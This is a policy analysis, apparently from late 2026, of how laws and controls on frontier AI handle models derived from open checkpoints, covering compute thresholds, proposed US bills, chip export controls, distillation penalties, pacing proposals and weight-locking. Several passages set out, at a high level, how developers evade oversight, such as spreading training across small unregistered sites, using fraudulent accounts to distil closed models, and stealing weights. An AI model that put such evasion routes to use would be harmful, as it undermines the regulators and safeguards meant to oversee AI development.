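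An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, had a similar clause for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would also have counted as a covered model if the fine-tuning passed a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Composer 2 might have passed the cost threshold, at an estimated $20 million to $50 million, but its base was far too small to be a covered model.

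### Proposals for new laws

Three federal bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026, and how far each would apply to derivative models depends on how it defines the models and developers it covers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the first, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Its requirements rise with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and Franklin said it focused on only a handful of companies. Under such a law, a small company that adapts a strong open checkpoint would have few or no duties, however capable its model. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.

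*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised version with the other two bills. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. An approval rule can cover an adapter without counting the base model's compute, but only if the derivative needs its own approval. If approving the base were enough, anyone could change the model after the test.

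The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials set limits on the growth of capabilities or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Those inputs could include RL compute and distilled data as well as pretraining, so regulators could limit the parts of training that an adapter pays for. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so the state definitions would still matter.

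California may go further. In November, officials and outside experts recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such standards would cover companies that adapt existing models, regardless of how much compute they use. They would also burden the small businesses that the European Commission deliberately spared, unless the state lets the requirements vary with the risk.

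An international treaty that limits training compute would face the same counting problem. If it capped the total compute behind a model, inspectors would have to know the training history of every base checkpoint. A separate cap on post-training would avoid this, because inspectors would need to count only the new compute. That cap would have to include continued pretraining, or a developer could avoid it by labeling post-training as continued pretraining.

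A cap on the compute used to adapt an existing model is hard to set. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped Composer 2, whose developer contributed perhaps 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of its training compute. It would not have stopped R1, whose extra training took about 5 × 10²² FLOP if the chips ran at 10% utilisation. To stop a project like R1, inspectors would have to find a cluster of about 200 chips running for a month.

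### Frontier models below the threshold

Compute thresholds can also miss capable models that are not derivatives. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, which is a problem for a test that outsiders are supposed to verify.

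*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the low figure includes post-training and RL. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If they did, Anthropic is a frontier developer and SB 53 requires it to publish a safety framework. But the law would not require a transparency report for most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

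As training methods improve, a fixed threshold will miss more capable models. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two, less than Kimi K2.5 took. Lawmakers could lower the threshold at the same rate, but after five years it would be about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or $29,000 of computing, and the law would cover thousands of harmless projects with weak models.

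The best defence of compute thresholds is that regulators can use them as a first filter to identify which companies to look at, then use other tests to decide what those companies must do. The European law already works partly like this, since a provider can argue that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing one. In California, where crossing the threshold brings only disclosure duties, covering a harmless model by mistake does little harm.

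Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports limiting the law to the largest developers, but only if the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) treats the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence about risks that later policies can use. To do that, the law needs to cover whichever companies reach a new ability first. If open-weight models reach the same ability four to seven months later, the first companies' reports also give early warning of what developers who adapt those models will soon be able to build.

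This defence is sound for learning about risks but weaker for controlling them, because no company has to act on the warning once a derivative has the ability. One of the catastrophic risks in SB 53 is a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention. Someone adapting an open checkpoint could build such a model and have no duties under the law. California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation (reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

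Companies have also discussed replacing compute with a different measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text after pretraining. Kaplan objects that the loss does not depend on RL. This is a serious flaw for derivatives, because a company that downloads a base model and improves it only through RL leaves its pretraining loss unchanged, so GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would score the same.

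### Regulating companies instead of models

If the compute behind each model is hard to add up, a law could instead cover companies by their size and activities. SB 53 does this in part with its $500 million revenue test. A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, went much further. Its tests of scale include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, over $500 million a year in AI research spending or AI revenue, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training with over 10²⁶ operations. The company must also control systems above a capability threshold. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a measure of this kind that would create a state AI safety commission to set that threshold and regulate the companies.

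A test based on a company's valuation avoids the question of whose compute went into a model. Cursor's Composer 2 fell far short of California's compute threshold, but SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, six times the initiative's valuation threshold. If Composer 2 had also met the capability requirement, the origin of its base model would not have mattered.

Regulators would still need to know what a covered company does with its chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload with its chip-hours, purpose, model and data, sort the workloads into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals. In their example, a company that puts 66% of its compute into capabilities research cuts that to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. Post-training on a downloaded checkpoint would count as research, like other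 training. So would experiments, which use most R&D compute but are left out by a threshold for individual models. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail if companies tried to cheat, but estimate that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

Tests based on company size work well for wealthy developers that adapt models, but they hardly cover those with little money. A group of ten people that spends $300,000 on post-training an open model would be too small to meet any of the initiative's tests of scale, and would use far less compute than California's threshold. To be sure of covering that group, a law would have to apply to what the model can do, or put duties on the company that published the base model and those that rent out the chips.

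## Strategies that depend on controlling those who train from scratch

A law can hardly cover every small team that adapts an open model, so most strategies for limiting dangerous AI focus on the few companies that can afford to train a leading model from scratch. These strategies work only if everyone else depends on those companies. Each strategy therefore makes an assumption about adapted models, which its supporters don't always state.

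| Strategy | What it controls | What it assumes about derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips and large training runs | Who can pretrain a strong model | Adaptation with few chips cannot produce a dangerous ability |
| Staged or withheld release | Who can use or copy a finished model | Followers cannot get the same ability from another base or teacher |
| Licensing of frontier models | Which models reach the public | A model stays about as dangerous as it was when the regulator tested it |
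| Agreements among leading companies to slow down | How fast the best models improve | Followers slow down too, or are too far behind to take the lead |

### Published, sold or kept in-house

Once a company publishes a model's weights, no later policy can remove the copies. If it keeps the weights and sells access, followers can still train on the outputs. Anthropic has tried to prevent this by restricting who can buy access. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company, said that in September 2025 it became the only frontier developer to refuse access to businesses anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by companies based in China or other restricted regions. Such a ban mainly stops customers who are honest about who they are, and in February 2026 Anthropic reported the 24,000 fraudulent accounts described earlier, though some may have been older than the ban.

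Withholding access to a model also withholds its outputs. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so outside developers learned that the ability existed but had no examples of it to train on. Withholding a model is expensive for the company. On the marketplace that Zhang and colleagues studied, a frontier model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks, so a company that waits three months while its rivals sell may miss the model's best period. A cautious company therefore has a reason to want laws or agreements that bind its rivals too.

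Withholding weights also works only if the company can keep them from thieves. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators in April 2026 that the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, so stealing them would be difficult but possible (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Without any distillation, a thief would have a base checkpoint as good as the leading models. Toner also said that in 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology, and that in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

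Licensing fails for a different reason, which is that anyone can change an open model after a regulator has tested it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to be able to block both a model's release and its use inside the company that made it (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). This could work for a closed model, because the developer controls every copy and the regulator can demand a new test after each change. But a regulator that tested the open model GLM-5.2 when it came out in June 2026 would have missed the hacking skills that post-training alone had added by the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August.

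A regulator could allow for this by fine-tuning the model before judging it, with about as much money as someone adapting it would plausibly have. But its testers would be limited to current methods, and outsiders will still have the weights when better ones arrive.

### Chips and large training runs

Chhabra called advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Chips are easier to control than weights because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. The arithmetic used earlier for training costs implies that, at 25% utilisation, a run the size of GPT-5's needs roughly 34,000 H800 chips for three months, and one the size of Kimi K2.5's needs about 3,000. The post-training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 would have needed about 70. A government can plausibly stop a company from getting 34,000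 chips, but 70 are easy to buy or rent.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, describes how Chinese developers get chips despite the controls. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres. American rules do not prevent this because they cover chip sales but not remote access. The remote access gap matters most for derivative models, since a small developer has little reason to own chips.

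Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls would also hinder distillation, because a developer needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. This is right for a new flagship model, since the developer still has to pretrain the student and run large-scale reinforcement learning (RL). But the minimum is tiny for a narrow model built on a free checkpoint. The student models in the controlled experiments described earlier took hundreds or thousands of chip-hours.

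Some researchers would go much further than export controls. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes a 2025 proposal for an international agreement that would ban pretraining above 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning above 10²³, monitor smaller runs down to 10²², and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The fine-tuning cap, like the one considered earlier, would have stopped Composer 2 but not R1. Registration would have constrained R1 more, since the same work would have taken over a year on 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed without registration. The agreement could not remove base checkpoints that people have already downloaded, including V3, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which all took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain.

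### Training without a large data centre

Limits on training runs work only if regulators can find the runs. A frontier data centre is too large and uses too much power to hide, but newer training methods let many small sites work on one model while exchanging little data. Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, modelled whether a determined developer could use these methods to evade the rules. If every site stayed below the strictest proposed registration limit, he estimated, the hardware needed to cross the proposed treaty's pretraining limit would cost $1.6 million. It would cost $31 million to cross the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and $3.8 billion to cross California's threshold of 10²⁶.

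Crossing a threshold in this way produces a weaker model than ordinary training with the same number of operations. Small sites have little memory, which limits the size of the model, and a small model gains less and less from further training. By Rahman's adjustment for quality, the 10²⁶ run would be equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary training, less than a third of the estimate for GPT-5. He thinks the adjustment penalizes mild overtraining too heavily, but this run would train its model about 50 times longer than is efficient. His conclusion that the method could match current frontier models is therefore less certain than his finding about the thresholds.

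The evidence also comes from much smaller runs. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and Rahman fitted several of his key estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. He expects that limiting internet speed and monitoring traffic would do little against such a developer. He recommends chip registers that count memory as well as speed, combined with inspections, financial investigation and rewards for whistleblowers. Spreading the work out wastes compute, so the developer would need more chips in total, which makes a register harder to evade.

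Developers who build derivatives have less need for distributed training as long as strong weights are free. After the quality adjustment, the $31 million run is equivalent to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what it took to train Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download. Hidden pretraining would become attractive only if companies stopped publishing good weights. A government that wanted to keep strong base models scarce would therefore have to stop both open releases and hidden training, because stopping only one would push developers towards the other.

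### Why control may still work

The best argument for controls is that they can affect small adapters through their suppliers. Thousands of teams can adapt an open checkpoint, but only a few companies publish one near the frontier, and most of those are Chinese and short of chips. If controls slow these companies down, every derivative of their models falls behind too, and regulators don't have to find the people who make them. Anthropic also observes that Chinese developers seem to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models to themselves. If new open weights stopped appearing, the base models available to adapters would be over a year behind the frontier within about twelve months.

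In this argument, broad ability depends on compute. According to Anthropic, one analysis of company plans found that Huawei would produce only 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimated that with tighter controls the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic argues that better algorithms don't make up for a lack of compute, because finding them takes experiments that need chips. Anthropic thinks the US might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped large-scale distillation.

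Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrain, and its forecast depends on enforcement working much better than it has so far. The May paper attributes most past gains in capability to using more compute. But in December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If most of the gains now come from methods, then followers that learn those methods from papers, the leaders' former employees or the leaders' outputs can make up for more of a chip shortage than the paper suggests. Chip shortages probably still limit these followers to some extent, because they spend heavily on experiments of their own.

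The argument is much weaker for narrow skills. A base model that is a year behind can still be good enough for one well-defined job, and whoever adapts it can choose the job. Once an open base model has the underlying knowledge, control over pretraining does little to limit who can build a system that does one harmful thing well, though it still limits who can offer one that does nearly everything well.

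### Months, and what to do with them

The opposing argument is that these controls delay others by only months. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. Export controls and bans on distillation were already in place when the group made that estimate, so it reflects what leaky controls achieve. The best-documented case is hacking, where an open model that could do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview arrived about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic had withheld both its weights and general access to it.

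Toner argued in 2025 against relying on non-proliferation. She reasoned that the first developer to reach a new ability pays a great deal for it, but the cost then falls quickly, and stopping the ability from spreading would require increasingly intrusive control over ordinary computing. She proposed treating the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability as a warning period, and using it to prepare defences. On this view, withholding a model is useful even if the ability eventually spreads, provided that somebody uses the delay to prepare.

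Mythos Preview offers some evidence that giving defenders early access can work. Anthropic gave it to security teams first, and in May reported that Firefox's developers, working with the model, had fixed more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025. But GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, described earlier, exploited flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. A fix protects people only once it is running on their machines, and many hospitals and factories run software that nobody updates for years.

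Defences also take longer in some fields than in others. A browser can update itself overnight, while a new vaccine needs trials and factories. An interval of four to seven months is therefore useful for updating browsers but nearly useless for developing vaccines, unless preparation begins before the ability appears. For dangers without a quick defence, keeping the ability out of open weights remains the better policy, although it only postpones the problem if followers can rebuild the ability.

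The warning also has to reach the people who would prepare. If a company keeps a new model secret for three months, much of the interval passes before anyone outside knows it has begun. In her Senate testimony, Toner recommended that developers share the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and data on how much they use AI to automate their own research.

### Slowing the leaders

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They worried that AI models might soon automate AI research and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach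 critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety work. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on common limits, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He noted that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Parekh (2026) reports in his newsletter that Anthropic also immediately adopted a 14-day version of the wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

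*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these measures would achieve. The estimates are medians of wide distributions.

| Measure | Modelled postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all office work |
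| 60-to-90-day wait | about 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for office work |

The first figure is so small because experiments, post-training and work on better algorithms continue during the delay, and the next training run starts later but with improved methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even a tenfold error would leave the postponement at less than a month. The result also fits the evidence from derivative models from Z.ai and Cursor, which made large gains between pretraining runs by working on a base they already had.

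The delay hardly changes the position of followers. Even if it had stopped all progress at every leading company for six weeks, a follower improving at Z.ai's rate of 16 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have closed less than 2 points of a gap of about 8. With a postponement of two or three days at one company, it gains about a tenth of a point. Developers who distil Anthropic's models would wait somewhat longer for the next one, and adapters who use open weights would not be affected.

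During the waiting period, a company could sell a new model to the public before its own researchers were allowed to use it. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because society sees a new ability before the developer builds on it. But a foreign competitor could also buy access and use the model for its own research from the first day, unless the seller detected and blocked such use. Open-weight models match closed ones released about four months earlier, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would leave researchers at the leading companies with better tools than anyone can download. The AI Futures Project has suggested a wait of nine months after training ends, which might leave American researchers with assistants no better than those a foreign competitor could download for free, and possibly worse.

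OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*. It called for limits on how smart AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a way of expressing the pretraining loss discussed earlier, as the measure. Downes (2026), in a commentary under the same title, read this as a roundabout way of saying that there are no limits. That is too dismissive, because a limit that stops a company until it can show adequate safeguards would be a real constraint. However, the announcement doesn't say who would judge the safeguards.

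*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher from METR, which evaluates AI models, who considers perplexity a much better measure than compute because so much progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity would catch an efficient small run that a FLOP threshold misses. It would also apply to a derivative without anyone reconstructing its training history, since a tester can measure the finished base model directly. But Kaplan's objection that perplexity ignores RL still applies.

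A limit on this scale would therefore stop the leaders from pretraining better models once they reached it, while followers carried on below it until they reached it too. Competition would then move to post-training, where a company with a free checkpoint is at less of a disadvantage. Any developer that had not signed the agreement could continue past the limit. If the leaders wait at the limit longer than followers need to catch up, they will lose the lead that the agreement was meant to use.

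### How much followers depend on leaders

The case for slowing the leaders depends partly on how fast followers would progress without them. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies stopped entirely, China would need about a year to catch up, longer than the four-to-eight-month lead suggests, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that American companies discovered. If the leaders slowed down, followers would have weaker models to distill and fewer new algorithms to use. The group adds that American companies could not currently protect their models from a determined government. If they raced ahead, China might steal the resulting models almost immediately, so slowing down while improving security could even lengthen the American lead.

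People who say that Chinese progress rests mostly on distillation often oppose slowing down because they fear losing the lead. But if they are right about distillation, the leaders would lose little ground by slowing down, since the followers would slow as well. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and she warns against basing policy on the idea that they only copy. If she is right, the leaders would lose ground faster by slowing down.

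To address the worry about China, Amodei would restrain it by other means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that he supports three bills on chip controls and argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland and his colleagues disagree about how much time is needed. They think making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any lead over China, so they want an agreement with China and would pause immediately to show that the US is serious. The AI Futures Project estimates that slowing down at home would gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

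Open weights make an international agreement harder to design. An agreement between the US and China could cover the companies that publish strong models and so cut off the supply of new base models. It could not slow the people who adapt models already published, and every month of waiting gives them more time to work. The longer an agreement lasts, the more the remaining risk comes from old weights combined with new post-training methods.

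### Penalties for distillation, and permission for it

Other measures target derivatives directly. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that companies which distil American models without permission now face almost no penalty beyond losing some accounts. Its *AI Distillation Attacks* suggests three responses. The US could put the companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, so suppliers would need a licence to sell them American chips and would normally be refused one. It could impose sanctions under a 2022 law on the theft of trade secrets, which requires the president to apply at least five of twelve listed penalties to anyone found responsible. Its standards agency, NIST, could write standards for minimum defences at the smaller companies that host or resell models.

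The sanctions depend on a new legal theory that the answers a company sells from its model can together amount to a trade secret. IAPS acknowledges that the theory is new and that experts disagree about how much distillation helps, but argues that the potential harm justifies acting early. Toner makes the more practical objection that defences against suspicious customers will also block legitimate ones, and that a company that concentrates on distillation may neglect hackers and dishonest employees, who can steal the weights. She would rather companies put their effort into measures that help against all of these threats, such as sharing information about them and monitoring for misuse of every kind.

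Penalties would mainly affect large companies that need American chips or foreign customers. A university group or small business that distils from an open-weight model breaks nobody's terms and has little to lose from a trade blacklist. But the large companies also publish the strong base models, so effective penalties would indirectly slow the small groups that adapt them, as chip controls do. Neither measure can remove capabilities from models that are already published.

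A contrary proposal is to let American open-weight developers distil from the leading closed models. Toner notes that researchers commonly distil commercial models and that companies tolerate this so long as the result doesn't compete with them. An American company that obeys the present rules therefore can't use the best closed models to train a strong general model for release, while its Chinese rivals have done so anyway. American open-weight models trail the best Chinese ones, and American companies that adapt open models have come to depend on Moonshot.

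The leaders would object that they paid for the teacher model and would be helping their competitors. Permission to distill could come with a fee, and the earlier market model suggests that customers would gain from the extra choice. The harder objection is that anyone can download the resulting open model. A skill that an American open model learned from a closed one would reach Chinese developers and criminals within days, without fraudulent accounts. Permission would therefore shorten the delay that withholding a model is meant to create. A government could allow distillation only from models at least several months old, or exclude dangerous skills such as hacking. The first condition would reduce the open developers' gain, and the second would be hard to check because skill at programming carries over to hacking.

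### Duties on hosts and weights that resist training

Governments could also put duties on the companies that run open models or rent out machines to train them. A model the size of Kimi K3 is too large for a home computer, so nearly everyone who uses or adapts it needs a host. Hosts can check who their customers are, keep records and refuse to serve versions with their safeguards removed. Regulating intermediaries could also work against distillation. In the campaigns that Anthropic described, one network of resellers ran about 20,000 of the fraudulent accounts, and IAPS thinks the sanctions law is broad enough to cover such resellers.

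A rule requiring hosts to check customers could cover only the largest new models for their first year. It would apply during the months when defenders most need time, and it would leave small models and ordinary home use alone. The checks would help only temporarily, because within about a year a model that needs no host can do what the large one did. They would also cost small providers more relative to their size, and expose data that some companies choose open models to keep private. Customers turned away in one country could still go to hosts in countries without such rules, a gap that chip controls also have.

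The publisher of a model could instead make its weights harder to adapt. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at Apple, that replaces parts of each layer with a much deeper stack of thin layers. The stack computes nearly the same thing and has about as many weights. With suitable software, the model runs almost as fast as before, but training it becomes less stable. Training also takes much more memory, because the computer has to keep intermediate results until it has worked out how to adjust the weights, whereas it can discard each result after using it when it only runs the model.

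The locking factor κ measures how well a model is protected against fine-tuning. A model has a factor of κ if reaching any given score on any task takes at least κ times as many chip-hours as with the original weights. In tests on Qwen3 models and on models pretrained for the study, fine-tuning took more compute while the models kept their abilities, and none of the workarounds tested brought the compute back down to a low level.

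The method raises the price of fine-tuning for everyone. If κ were 10, a fine-tuning job on Kimi K2.6 that costs $2,250 today would cost $22,500, and a project like R1's post-training would cost $2.9 million instead of $294,000. A government or a rich company could pay that, but a hospital adapting a model for its own records might not be able to. Sakamoto and colleagues accept that no lock can stop someone with enough compute to pretrain an equivalent model or distil one from the locked model's outputs. If one such group published its unlocked model, everyone else could adapt it at the old price.

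Publishers would have to choose to lock their models against further training, and many have reasons not to. A company that locks its model loses some of the benefit of outsiders' work, and customers who want to adapt the weights will go to a competitor that doesn't lock its own. A law could require every publisher in a country to lock its largest models, but weights already published would stay as easy to train as they are now.
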